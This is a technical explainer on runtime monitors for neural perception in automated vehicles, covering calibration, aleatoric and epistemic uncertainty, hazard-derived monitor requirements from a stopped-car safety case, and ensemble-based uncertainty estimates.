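# Runtime monitoring of neural perception with explainable uncertainty estimates in automated driving

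## What a perception monitor is and what it can observe

A perception monitor is a component of an automated vehicle that checks, during driving, whether the output of the vehicle's neural networks is reliable. Automated vehicles sense their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A perception network, which developers train on labelled examples, turns the sensor data into objects, classes, distances or labelled pixels. Sometimes this output does not match the scene. Such an error is called a misperception, and the output itself often contains no sign of it. The monitor runs alongside the network and assesses its current output. If the output appears unreliable, the monitor triggers a fallback, in which the vehicle slows down, uses another sensor, alerts the driver or stops.

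*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024), a survey of the field, gives two of the reasons why testing a perception network before release is not enough. Developers train the network on examples rather than writing down its rules, so nobody can say exactly where it stops working. Test campaigns also cannot cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of conditions in which a driving function is designed to work, including roads, weather, light and speeds.

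### One camera frame through the chain

Suppose a car approaches a crossing at dusk and a pedestrian stands at the kerb. The perception network, here a detector, takes a camera frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a score between 0 and 1. Software discards the boxes whose score falls below a threshold. A tracker matches the remaining boxes with those from earlier frames, combining the pedestrian's boxes into one track with a position and a speed. The planner uses the tracks to choose a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking.

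Each stage takes the previous stage's output as its description of the world. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, describes how uncertainty passes from state estimation into predictions, decisions and finally actuation. If the pedestrian's score falls just below the threshold, the tracker receives no box and the planner plans as if the kerb were empty. Because the car is approaching the crossing, this missed object is also a hazardous misperception, meaning one that could lead to harm in the current driving situation. Mistaking a tree for a street lamp, an example from Ferreira and colleagues, may not change the car's behaviour at all.

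Conventional safety monitors check the system's decisions, usually without checking the perceived state of the world on which those decisions are based. Ferreira and colleagues illustrate the problem with an emergency braking system. A laser scanner can measure the distance to an obstacle but cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it need only slow a little. A car that stopped for everything would be nearly useless. Raw camera pixels contain the missing information, but no simple rule can extract it, so the monitor has to observe the perception network itself.

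### What the monitor can read

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) sorts monitors by whether they take their data from the input, the network's inner activations or its output. Monitors can also use data from other sensors and records of the driving conditions.

| What the monitor reads | A check that this allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
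| Sensor input | Compare noise, lighting or image structure with normal training images | Does not show how this particular network will handle the image |
| Internal activations | Compare inner-layer values with those from training, or train a classifier on them | The most useful layer differs between datasets |
| Outputs | Examine scores, flickering boxes or implausible box sizes | Less detail than the inner layers; a missed object leaves no box |
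| Other sensors | Compare the labelled road surface with lidar points, or the detections of two cameras | Suits geometry, but hardly helps with class labels |
| Weather, light or location | Look up how often the network erred in such conditions | Frames that share the conditions receive the same estimate |

Location can be useful to a monitor when a vehicle repeats its routes. Rahman and colleagues describe a robot whose monitor predicted how well its pedestrian detector would perform at a place from earlier visits there, and used these predictions to allow or refuse autonomous operation.

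None of these sources contains the true scene, which is available only during development, when human annotators draw boxes around the objects. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) states the difficulty formally. Safety conditions concern physical quantities such as distance and velocity, but its monitor receives only images and must infer those quantities from them. Developers therefore have to use labelled data to decide beforehand what counts as suspicious, and hope that the same criteria work on the road.

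In *LFA*, for example, Keser and Knoll (2026) built a monitor for object detectors. They trained a detector on driving images, froze it, and ran it on a separate set of labelled images. They matched a detection with a labelled object of the same class if the overlap of their boxes was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. Any frame with an unmatched object counted as an error frame. They then trained a small second network on these examples to predict, from four inner layers of the detector, whether a new frame contained a missed object.

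Keser and Knoll compared a monitor that reads a detector's inner layers with one that reads only its confidence scores. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a monitor ranks a random frame with an error as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. On KITTI, a set of 7,481 urban driving images, reading the inner layers raised AUROC from 0.85 to 0.91 for one detector and from 0.74 to 0.84 for another. On the larger and more varied BDD100K, both gains were below 0.02, and the weaker result was 0.72. Inner activations contain information that the scores lack, but how much of it a monitor can use depends heavily on the data.

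Missed objects deserve this special treatment because they have no box to which an uncertainty estimate could be attached. They are also common. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) recounts an experiment in which most of a detector's errors on driving images from outside its training set were misses. Besides judging the whole frame, a monitor can look for gaps in detections across frames or camera views. If a tracked pedestrian vanishes between two frames, or if the detector finds a car in only one image of a stereo pair, it has probably missed something. Neither check helps with an object that the detector misses in every frame and view.

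### Why a confidence score is not an error probability

Boxes with a score of 0.9 may be right more or less than 90 per cent of the time. In many networks the score comes from a softmax, a function that exponentiates the raw scores for the possible classes and divides each result by their sum. The outputs add up to one, as probabilities do, but the softmax does not ensure that they match how often the network is right. For example, if the raw scores are 2 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "cyclist", the softmax gives the pedestrian 0.88. Doubling all the network's raw scores would raise this to 0.98 without changing which classes it picks, so it would still make the same mistakes.

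A user would want calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that a small 5-layer image classifier of an older design was close to calibrated, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but far more confident than its accuracy justified. They explain that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training keeps raising its confidence because this still reduces the training penalty. In one of their runs, the error on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while calibration worsened.

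This does not hold for all neural networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that some of the newest image classifiers at the time were among the best calibrated, and concluded that architecture strongly affects calibration. Calibration also varies among detectors. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the average gap between confidence and correctness stayed at or below 0.03 for YOLO-family detectors in both clear and bad weather, while DETR, which has a different design, had the largest gap. A small average can still hide larger gaps, because miscalibration can differ by class, object size and image region, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out. For example, a detector may be well calibrated on thousands of nearby cars but badly calibrated on the few distant pedestrians.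 Engineers therefore have to measure calibration for the detector they use and the conditions it will face.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate is a number attached to an output that should rise with the chance or size of an error. It can be high because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because knowledge is missing (epistemic uncertainty). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Watching more throws of a fair coin doesn't help anyone predict the next one. Someone who doesn't know whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail" may be just as unsure, but can find the answer in a dictionary.

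Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training data would not remove it. For example, a distant pedestrian may appear in the camera image as a dozen blurred pixels that would also fit a signpost. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned, and more or better data could reduce it. A three-wheeled delivery cart is an example if the training images contained no such vehicle, even when the cart is close and in perfect focus.

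The kind of uncertainty matters because a car can slow down and look again, and its makers can collect more data. The blurred pedestrian may appear larger in an image taken a second later. A second look at the cart would show the same unknown vehicle, so the lasting remedy is to add such vehicles to the training set. If the car had to act at once on its best guess, the distinction would perhaps not matter, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often argue this way.

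The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can shift. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes that overlap in one measurement can separate completely once a second is available. A lidar return might distinguish the pedestrian from the signpost, in which case the ambiguity is irreducible only for a system restricted to that camera. Khan and colleagues classify uncertainty from weather as aleatoric when the weather simply varies, and as epistemic when developers have modelled or tested it too little. Anyone interpreting an "aleatoric" label on a monitor's output should always ask which inputs the developers held fixed.

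### Three kinds of distribution shift

Epistemic uncertainty matters most under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and calibrate a system and the data it receives in use. The first kind of shift is degraded sensing, such as when dead pixels, electronic noise or water drops on the lens corrupt the image of an ordinary street. In the second kind, the sensors work properly but the place or conditions are new, such as when a network trained in sunny suburbs is used in snow or in a foreign city. The third kind is a new type of object. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in view of a network trained on Cityscapes. This set of street images has no class for dogs, so any class the network assigns to the dog will be wrong.

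They classify these problems slightly differently, grouping sensor faults with changes in weather and light. They treat semantic shift, in which a familiar class takes an unfamiliar form, as a separate category. Examples are an overturned truck or, for a network trained in summer, pedestrians in winter clothes. The distinction affects which fallback is useful. A backup sensor can replace a faulty camera, and software can sometimes remove haze from an image, but neither enables the network to recognize a kind of object it wasn't trained on, such as a dog. The vehicle must react to such an object without relying on the same network for a better classification.

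A monitor that detects shift well may still detect errors poorly, because a network can process many unfamiliar images correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue that developers should judge a monitor by the wrong outputs it catches and use the kinds of shift to decide what to test. The two ways a monitor can fail also depend on whether the perception output is correct. It can raise no alarm during a misperception (a missed alarm) or raise one when the output is correct, however strange the image (a false alarm).

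### Other families of monitor

Several kinds of monitor work without an uncertainty estimate. Activation-pattern monitors, for example, record how the network's neurons behaved on the training data. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes such a monitor. Its simplest version stores the lowest and highest value that each chosen neuron took in training, and warns when a value falls outside that range on the road. A warning guarantees that no training image was close to the current one, as measured by those neurons' values, but it does not establish that the network's output is wrong. On a laboratory track, this version gave false alarms in 0.62 per cent of cases. Widening the stored ranges to allow for small disturbances cut the rate to 0.125 per cent, while the monitor still detected darkness, construction sites and ice about as often. If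 those rates hold per frame, a camera running at ten frames a second would trigger a false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16.

Consistency monitors look for contradictions between sensors, between modules or over time. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) organise such diagnostic information in a graph to detect and locate faults, and test the method in simulation on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Temporal-logic monitors check a written rule over a stretch of time, for example that the clearance to a pedestrian has stayed above two metres. With clearances of 3.1, 2.4 and 2.6 metres, the rule holds with a margin of 0.4 metres, the smallest of the three margins. The true clearances are unknown, so Hoxha and colleagues compute a lower bound on that margin from the errors their image-based predictor made on calibration data. Their monitor therefore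 also uses a technique from the uncertainty family.

An uncertainty-based monitor estimates the chance of error directly, as a graded score, and needs neither a second sensor nor a written rule. But the score often comes from the same network that makes the mistakes, so the monitor can miss a confident error that a lidar would have contradicted. Ferreira and colleagues concede that a sound estimate of the network's uncertainty would in theory be all a monitor needs. In 2024, however, they judged the provably accurate methods too slow for real-time use and the approximations still either too computationally demanding or too unreliable for safety-critical systems.

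### What "explainable" can mean

An explainable uncertainty estimate comes with a reason that a person can check. The term "explainable" is used in at least four senses in the literature. In the simplest, the monitor reports whether the uncertainty comes from an ambiguous image or from too little training on similar images.

A second kind of explanation identifies the operating condition responsible for unreliable perception. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that groups frames by conditions and attaches a readable rule to each group. For example, one group centres on clear weather, a city street, daytime and an image contrast of 0.67, and its rule predicts no misperception.

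The explanation can also mark a region of the input, usually with a heat map over the image. One method creates this map by hiding random parts of the image and recording how the detection changes. Such maps are easy to view, but their reliability is less certain. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) notes that hiding parts of an image creates images unfamiliar to the detector, and that earlier studies had not examined whether measures of explanation quality stay stable across driving datasets.

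Finally, "explainable" can describe a number that readers can trace to data. If the network misperceived 12 of 400 labelled frames taken in light rain, the monitor can report a 3 per cent error rate for light rain, and anyone with the frames can repeat the count. The uncertainty wrapper, a separate readable model that assigns error probabilities from the conditions of use, provides both this traceability and an explanation by operating condition.

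Some outputs that researchers call interpretable fit none of these descriptions. For example, Keser and Knoll show that their monitor gave the most weight to the detector's second layer on KITTI and its third on BDD100K. This may interest a network designer, but it gives no reason to believe or doubt a particular alarm. Keser and Knoll also note that the classification does not use these weights directly.

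The best explanation depends on who needs it. An engineer needs one that identifies a cause they can fix. If misses cluster in low-contrast images, the remedy might be a different exposure setting, more training images taken at dusk or a narrower operational design domain (ODD). A heat map that highlights a smear on the lens is useful to the engineer even without a probability attached. The engineer still has to test the suspected cause, because a condition can accompany errors without causing them. For example, rain may appear to cause errors that were due to darkness if most of the rainy frames were also dark.

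An assessor, who judges whether the vehicle is acceptably safe, needs a claim to check. The claim belongs in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For example, the claim might be that in daylight on dry city streets the network misperceives at most a stated share of frames, and that the resulting hazards stay below an agreed limit. To support such a claim, Salvi and colleagues count misperceptions within each group of conditions, add a margin for sampling error, and link the result to the safety of the whole driving function. A heat map is of little use to the assessor because it covers one frame and gives no rate. The misperception rate doesn't show the engineer why the network failed on a given frame, and misperceptions must be counted again after each retraining.

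## Deciding which perception errors the monitor must catch

Perception networks err too often for a vehicle to trigger a fallback at every error. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) tested a lidar detector that missed the car directly ahead in about 5 per cent of frames, or about once every two seconds at ten frames a second. Most of these misses do no harm, because the tracker fills short gaps. Developers therefore derive the monitor's requirement from a hazard. They specify the driving situation, which misperception is dangerous in it, how long that misperception must last to cause harm, how early the alarm must come and how often the monitor may fail.

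### Hazards without a malfunction

A perception network can cause a crash while every part of the vehicle works as designed. The older ISO 26262 series covers faults in electronics and software, such as a failed chip. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without such a fault. It applies to emergency braking systems and to driving automation, from simple assistance to full automation. ISO lists it as due for revision.

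Under ISO (2022), such a hazard requires both a functional insufficiency and a triggering condition. The insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range. The triggering condition is a specific feature of the driving scenario that activates the insufficiency. In one example from the standard, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle, perhaps a bend that placed it straight ahead. A monitor can look for triggering conditions during a drive, but the insufficiency usually remains until developers change the system.

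ISO 21448 also requires an acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk developers may leave in the system. In the standard's example, developers use traffic statistics to set a limit of one accident per X kilometres, with X left unspecified.

### Writing down the operating conditions

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), specifies how to describe an operational design domain (ODD). It divides the conditions into scenery (such as roads, junctions and traffic lights), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). An ODD statement includes or excludes particular values of these conditions, sometimes only in combination. For example, Salvi and colleagues include city streets at night but exclude them in clear weather when the image has a certain brightness, contrast and clearness.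 They give a single value for each image property rather than a range, so a reader cannot tell where the exclusion ends.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, show how to derive measurable limits from a hazard. In their example, a self-parking car must not hit a pedestrian while it is moving. They break the collision into a chain of events, from the pedestrian's presence through detection and braking to the impact, and list the conditions that affect each event. Fog and sun angle affect detection, a wet surface affects braking, and speed affects both. They trace the hazard back to these conditions with a fault tree, a diagram that joins causes with "and" or "or". They then divide each condition into numerical classes. For example, heavy rain starts at 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the densest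 fog has visibility below 60 metres.

A decision tree trained on simulated drives further refined the limits. Two of the printed rules conflict. Under the same light, fog and sun conditions, one rule excludes speeds above 43.8 km/h, while another allows speeds above 56.6 km/h if rain stays below a limit. Engineers should check learned limits for such conflicts before a monitor enforces them.

ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions where the vehicle will drive. If the ODD excludes fog and a town where it will drive has foggy mornings, the vehicle needs a fallback for when it leaves its ODD. The standard does not cover how to monitor the conditions.

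### The stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues developed a template for the part of a safety case that connects crashes to errors in single frames. They demonstrated it on a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h in a small city. The car is supposed to brake at a comfortable 2.01 m/s² and stop 4 metres behind the vehicle, so at 40 km/h it has to start braking about 35 metres away.

The dangerous misperception in this situation is a missed object. A single missed frame has no effect, because the tracker keeps the stopped vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. The tracker then drops the vehicle, and the road appears empty to the planner, which may accelerate.

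Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find the shortest interruption of braking that leads to a crash. In the worst case, the interruption begins 19.65 metres from the stopped vehicle and lasts 0.48 seconds. We can check this using their figures. The car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s when the interruption begins. After half a second of full acceleration, it is travelling at 9.4 m/s with 15.3 metres left, but it needs 15.6 metres to stop under emergency braking. A car with stronger brakes could tolerate a longer interruption.

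At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. Adding the nine frames before the tracker drops the vehicle gives 14 misses, or 1.4 seconds. In that time, a car at a steady 40 km/h would travel about 15.6 metres. In the worst case above, the car is already braking when the misses begin and covers about 12 metres.

The alarm has to come well before the end of this period. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reactive methods, which act once the vehicle has observed or inferred a problem, from proactive ones, which keep a safe option open while the situation is still uncertain. Braking in response to an alarm is reactive, so the monitor's computing time and the brakes' response time must both fit within the period.

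In the stopped-car scenario, the deadline falls 1.38 seconds after the misses begin (0.9 seconds for the tracker and 0.48 for the interruption). If the monitor needs 0.1 seconds to process a frame and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond, the monitor has about 1.1 seconds, or roughly ten frames, to detect the problem. An alarm before the ninth miss would be better, because the car could keep braking gently.

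### How often the monitor may fail

Salay and colleagues estimate the crash rate by multiplying how often the situation occurs, how often it contains enough misses to be hazardous, and how often those misses end in a crash. They assume that intersections are 500 metres apart and that each has a stopped vehicle, and they cautiously count every hazardous set of misses as a crash.

The detector's miss rate was estimated from labelled frames with a car ahead, and a margin for sampling error was added at 99 per cent confidence. In ordinary scenes the detector missed the car in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 frames, and the margin raised this to 6.7 per cent. In crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, it missed the car in 4.5 per cent of frames. But the test set contained only 67 such frames, so the margin raised the figure to 11 per cent.

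A full stop from 40 km/h takes up to 55 frames. Salay and colleagues counted a stop as hazardous if it contained at least 14 misses, whether or not they were consecutive. This rule is cautious because it also counts harmless stops, such as one with two separate runs of nine misses. If *p* is the miss rate per frame and misses are independent, the probability of a hazardous stop is the sum of C(55, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(55 − *k*) for *k* from 14 to 55, where C(55, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of 55. The probability is about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 for crowded ones. The average, weighted by how common each kind of scene is, is about 1 in 10,000 stops.

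Salay and colleagues' final bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, which amounts to one crash every 5,000 kilometres at two stops per kilometre. Although the detector missed fewer cars in crowded scenes, these scenes contribute 89 per cent of the bound because so few crowded frames were available. If the same 4.5 per cent miss rate had come from 1,479 frames, the bound would be almost nine times lower with no change to the detector. Labelling more crowded scenes would therefore be a cheap first step.

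A monitor adds another factor to the product, the share of hazardous cases in which it gives no timely alarm. Suppose the acceptance criterion allows one crash of this type in 5 million kilometres, and without the monitor there would be one in 5,000 kilometres. The monitor could miss at most one hazardous case in 1,000. The full requirement might read: "When the detector begins to miss a stopped car within 35 metres in the vehicle's lane, the monitor raises an alarm within ten frames in at least 99.9 per cent of hazardous cases."

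### Dependence between frames

All these figures assume that a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. Suppose a detector misses a car in one frame out of ten. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the car in 14 frames in a row is 0.1¹⁴, or 10⁻¹⁴. If it always misses the car in either all 14 frames or none of them, the probability is 0.1.

Real frames lie between these extremes. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show the same car against nearly the same background. If the car's shape, its paint or the background causes a miss in the first frame, it will probably cause one in the second. Sensor noise changes from frame to frame, and distance and viewing angle change gradually, so the detector may also recover. In an example from Salay and colleagues, position errors caused by rain or snow can be treated as independent, whereas those caused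 by a car's reflective surface recur in every frame.

The table uses a simple model to show how much it matters whether misses occur in consecutive frames. In every row, the detector misses the car in 10 per cent of frames on average, and only the probability that one miss follows another changes.

| Probability of a miss after a miss | Probability of 14 misses in 14 given frames |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 1 in 100 trillion |
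| 0.5 | about 1 in 82,000 |
| 0.9 | about 1 in 39 |
| 1 (all fail together) | 1 in 10 |

A test that only counts missed frames would give all four detectors the same score. Halving the average miss rate in the third row, with the 0.9 unchanged, would only halve the risk. Reducing the 0.9 to 0.5 would cut the risk about 2,000-fold, even if the average miss rate stayed the same.

Salay and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence between frames is reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the detector may miss in every frame if it misses them in one. Suppose it never recognises one in 1,000 stopped vehicles, perhaps a rare type of trailer. The average miss rate would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but one stop in 1,000 would be hazardous, ten times the bound Salay and colleagues calculated for all causes combined.

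Engineers therefore need labelled sequences in which they can follow each object across frames. They should count encounters as well as frames, because 50 frames of one parked van provide much less evidence than 50 frames of different vehicles. The usual margin of sampling error assumes independent frames, so it would be too narrow for the frames of the van.

The monitor's failures can also be correlated. If they were independent, a monitor that flags half of the frames in which perception misses an object would fail to flag ten such frames in a row about once in 1,000 times. If the cause of a failure, such as an unusual trailer, persists through all ten frames, the monitor may fail to flag any of them half the time. Developers should therefore measure how often the monitor raises an alarm in time over whole hazardous sequences.

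### Missed objects, phantom objects, wrong classes and wrong distances

The stopped-car requirement covers only missed objects. Other misperceptions become dangerous in different ways, so they need requirements of their own.

| Error | When it is hazardous | What the requirement should limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Braking stops or never starts | Consecutive misses within a given distance |
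| Phantom object | The car brakes or swerves for nothing | Duration of the phantom and strength of the reaction |
| Wrong class | The true class calls for a different reaction | Specific confusions, such as a pedestrian taken for a vehicle |
| Wrong distance | The car brakes too late or turns too early | Size of the error and how long it persists in one direction |

Phantom objects, such as the road sign mistaken for a vehicle, complicate the choice of fallback. Slowing down is usually a sensible response to a suspected missed object, but braking for a phantom is itself a hazard because a vehicle behind may not stop in time. If the monitor reports only "perception unreliable", the planner cannot distinguish between these situations.

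If the detector always places the stopped vehicle 4 metres too far away, comfortable braking uses up the entire planned gap. Distance errors that alternate between too near and too far can partly cancel out in the tracker, but they can also distort the estimated speed. An error of half a metre between frames a tenth of a second apart corresponds to a speed error of 5 m/s. Salay and colleagues describe how repeated position errors could make an oncoming car seem slower than it is, so that the automated vehicle turns left in front of it.

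A wrong class often matters less than a wrong position. If a van in the lane is labelled as a truck, the car still has to stop. Labelling a cyclist as a pedestrian may matter more, because the planner could expect the cyclist to move at walking pace.

Engineers can find out which perception errors affect driving most by inserting them into simulated drives and counting the crashes. Salay and colleagues propose this method for estimating how often a misperception leads to harm. For example, the perception system could miss a car for five frames, miss it for 14 frames or place it 2 metres too far away in the same set of drives. If the tracker and planner compensate for an error in nearly every drive, the monitor can give it low priority in that situation. The result holds only for the tracker, planner and brakes in the simulation. If the tracker dropped objects after three misses instead of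 nine, missing a car would become dangerous after eight frames instead of 14.

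## Computing an uncertainty estimate from the network

To meet a requirement like the one for the stopped car, a monitor needs a number that rises when the perception network is likely to be wrong. Engineers can compute it from one run of the network, from the disagreement between several runs, or from a comparison with stored training data. These methods differ in how much computation they need and in whether they capture ambiguity in the image (aleatoric uncertainty) or gaps in what the network has learned (epistemic uncertainty). Engineers must calibrate the result before interpreting it as an error probability.

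### Softmax entropy

The simplest estimate uses the class probabilities that the network already outputs. Their entropy measures how evenly the network spreads probability over the classes:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

With two classes, the entropy is 0 bits if one class has all the probability and 1 bit if each has half. The earlier softmax output of 0.88 for "pedestrian" and 0.12 for "cyclist" has an entropy of 0.53 bits. The calculation takes a few multiplications per object, so it adds almost nothing to the runtime.

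Entropy should capture the total uncertainty about the class, but it is computed from the probabilities, so errors in them carry over to it. Doubling the raw scores in that example lowers the entropy from 0.53 to 0.13 bits. A single network can also assign a high probability to one class when the object is unlike anything in its training set, and the entropy is then low.

On data similar to the training data, more elaborate methods improve little on an ordinary network's uncertainty estimate. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 18 methods on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs. Most scored within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary network at separating wrong classifications from correct ones. A developer should therefore measure softmax entropy first and use a more elaborate method only if it performs better.

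### Predicted variance

Class probabilities contain no information about whether a box is in the right place. To estimate errors in distance or size, developers can give the network a second output that predicts the variance of the first. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, did this for detectors that place 3D boxes around objects from camera images or lidar points. For each coordinate of the box centre, training minimises

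L = ½ (error² / σ² + ln σ²)

where σ² is the predicted variance. Suppose the network places a car 2 metres too far away. If it predicted a variance of 1 m², the penalty is 2.0. A variance of 4 m², which matches the squared error, lowers the penalty to 1.19, and an exaggerated 16 m² raises it again to 1.51. Over many examples, the network learns to predict large variances for the sorts of objects it tends to misplace, such as distant or half-hidden ones.

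The method needs only one run and a few extra outputs. It targets aleatoric uncertainty, and its formula does not force the variance to be large for an unfamiliar object. Beemelmanns and colleagues checked whether intervals built from the variances contained the true value as often as they should, for example 90 per cent of the time for a 90 per cent interval. For the box centre, the average difference between the expected and actual frequencies over all interval levels was 4.4 percentage points with cameras and 4.7 with lidar. For the direction an object faces, it was 11.4 points with cameras and 14.6 with lidar.

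### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen activations so that the network doesn't depend too much on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this while the car drives. The network processes the same image several times, each time with different activations switched off, and the monitor measures how much the outputs vary. The car stores only one network but has to run it repeatedly.

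A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where the training data determined the answer and may disagree elsewhere. In both methods, the disagreement should capture epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of five networks needs five times the memory and computation of one.

Object detectors complicate the comparison because every run returns its own list of boxes. The monitor first has to work out which boxes belong to the same object. Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnsemble*, used the following procedure for five runs:

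1. Sort all the boxes from all the runs by confidence.
2. Add each box to an existing cluster if it has the same class and overlaps the cluster by more than 0.7, and otherwise start a new cluster with it.
3. Average the boxes in each cluster, giving more weight to the confident ones, and compute how widely their edges scatter.
4. Take the highest confidence in the cluster and multiply it by the share of runs that found the object.

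If three of the five runs find a pedestrian and the highest confidence is 0.9, the final score is 0.9 × 3/5 = 0.54. Yang and colleagues found that this multiplication reduced the average gap between confidence and correctness from 13.4 to 10.4 percentage points. When they used the average confidence instead, the gap was 14.1 points.

Yang and colleagues also found a way to avoid running the detector repeatedly. Their method uses DETR-type detectors, in which an encoder turns the image into features and a decoder searches those features with a set of learned vectors called object queries. Each query returns one possible object. One way to train these detectors uses five groups of queries and normally discards four of them afterwards. Yang and colleagues keep all five and prevent the groups from exchanging information, so one pass through the decoder yields five separate lists of detections.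 The same approach also works with Monte Carlo dropout if the decoder receives five copies of one group.

### Splitting the entropy into two parts

Several predictions for the same object make it possible to calculate separate figures for the two kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard formula for an ensemble:

total uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction

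aleatoric part = average of the members' entropies

epistemic part = total uncertainty − aleatoric part

The epistemic part of the uncertainty is the mutual information between the class and the choice of ensemble member. It measures how much the prediction would change if one knew which member had made it.

Suppose an ensemble of two members classifies an image as "pedestrian" or "signpost". If both members give (0.5, 0.5), the average is also (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, which leaves 0 bits for disagreement, so all of the uncertainty is attributed to ambiguity in the image.

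Suppose one member gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99). The average is again (0.5, 0.5) and the total is 1 bit. But each member is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.08 bits, so about 0.92 bits come from disagreement. A monitor that used only the average could not distinguish this case from the previous one.

For distances and other numerical outputs, variance can replace entropy. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) uses the law of total variance to split the total into an aleatoric part, which is the average of the members' variances, and an epistemic part, which is the variance of their predictions. If one of two members places a car at 20 metres and the other at 24, each with a variance of 1 m², the aleatoric part is 1 m² and the epistemic part is 4 m². The total of 5 m² corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.2 metres.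 However, variance is an incomplete summary because very different distributions can have the same variance.

### Why the split often fails

If the formula worked as intended, the two parts would often vary independently, with a blurred but familiar pedestrian raising one and a sharp image of a strange vehicle raising the other. On ImageNet, however, Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two parts ranked images in much the same order. The rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods to which the formula applied, where 1 means identical orders. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

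Aleatoric and epistemic estimates can also serve each other's purposes. *Position*, a 2025 essay on uncertainty in language-model agents, recounts findings that aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar images about as well as epistemic ones did, and that epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as aleatoric ones did. Training affects how closely the two estimates correlate. In an experiment in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), their correlation was 0.985 for a pretrained network and 0.312 for one trained from scratch.

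The formula itself causes some of the trouble. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of the two parts. If one of two members is certain of "pedestrian" and the other gives "signpost" a probability of 0.1, the total is 0.286 bits, of which the formula attributes 0.234 to ambiguity (the aleatoric part) and only 0.052 to disagreement. The paper proves that, for two members and two classes, no other pair of predictions with this total contains more disagreement. So when both members are confident and favour the same class, the aleatoric part must be larger, whatever the real cause of the uncertainty.

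Adding members loosens this limit. With four members that are certain and a fifth that assigns "signpost" a probability of 0.1, disagreement makes up 34 per cent of the total uncertainty instead of 18. Larger networks have the opposite effect because they tend to be more confident. In tests on small photographs, Christensen and colleagues saw the epistemic share fall to about 20 per cent for their largest networks. A developer who upgrades to a larger perception network could therefore see the epistemic estimate drop and wrongly conclude that the new network has learned more about rare objects.

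*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) points out that mutual information also behaves oddly under complete ignorance, when one would expect the epistemic part to be highest. If the members' probabilities for "pedestrian" are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a natural way to represent knowing nothing, the formula gives 0.28 bits, less than a third of what the two overconfident members in the earlier example produced.

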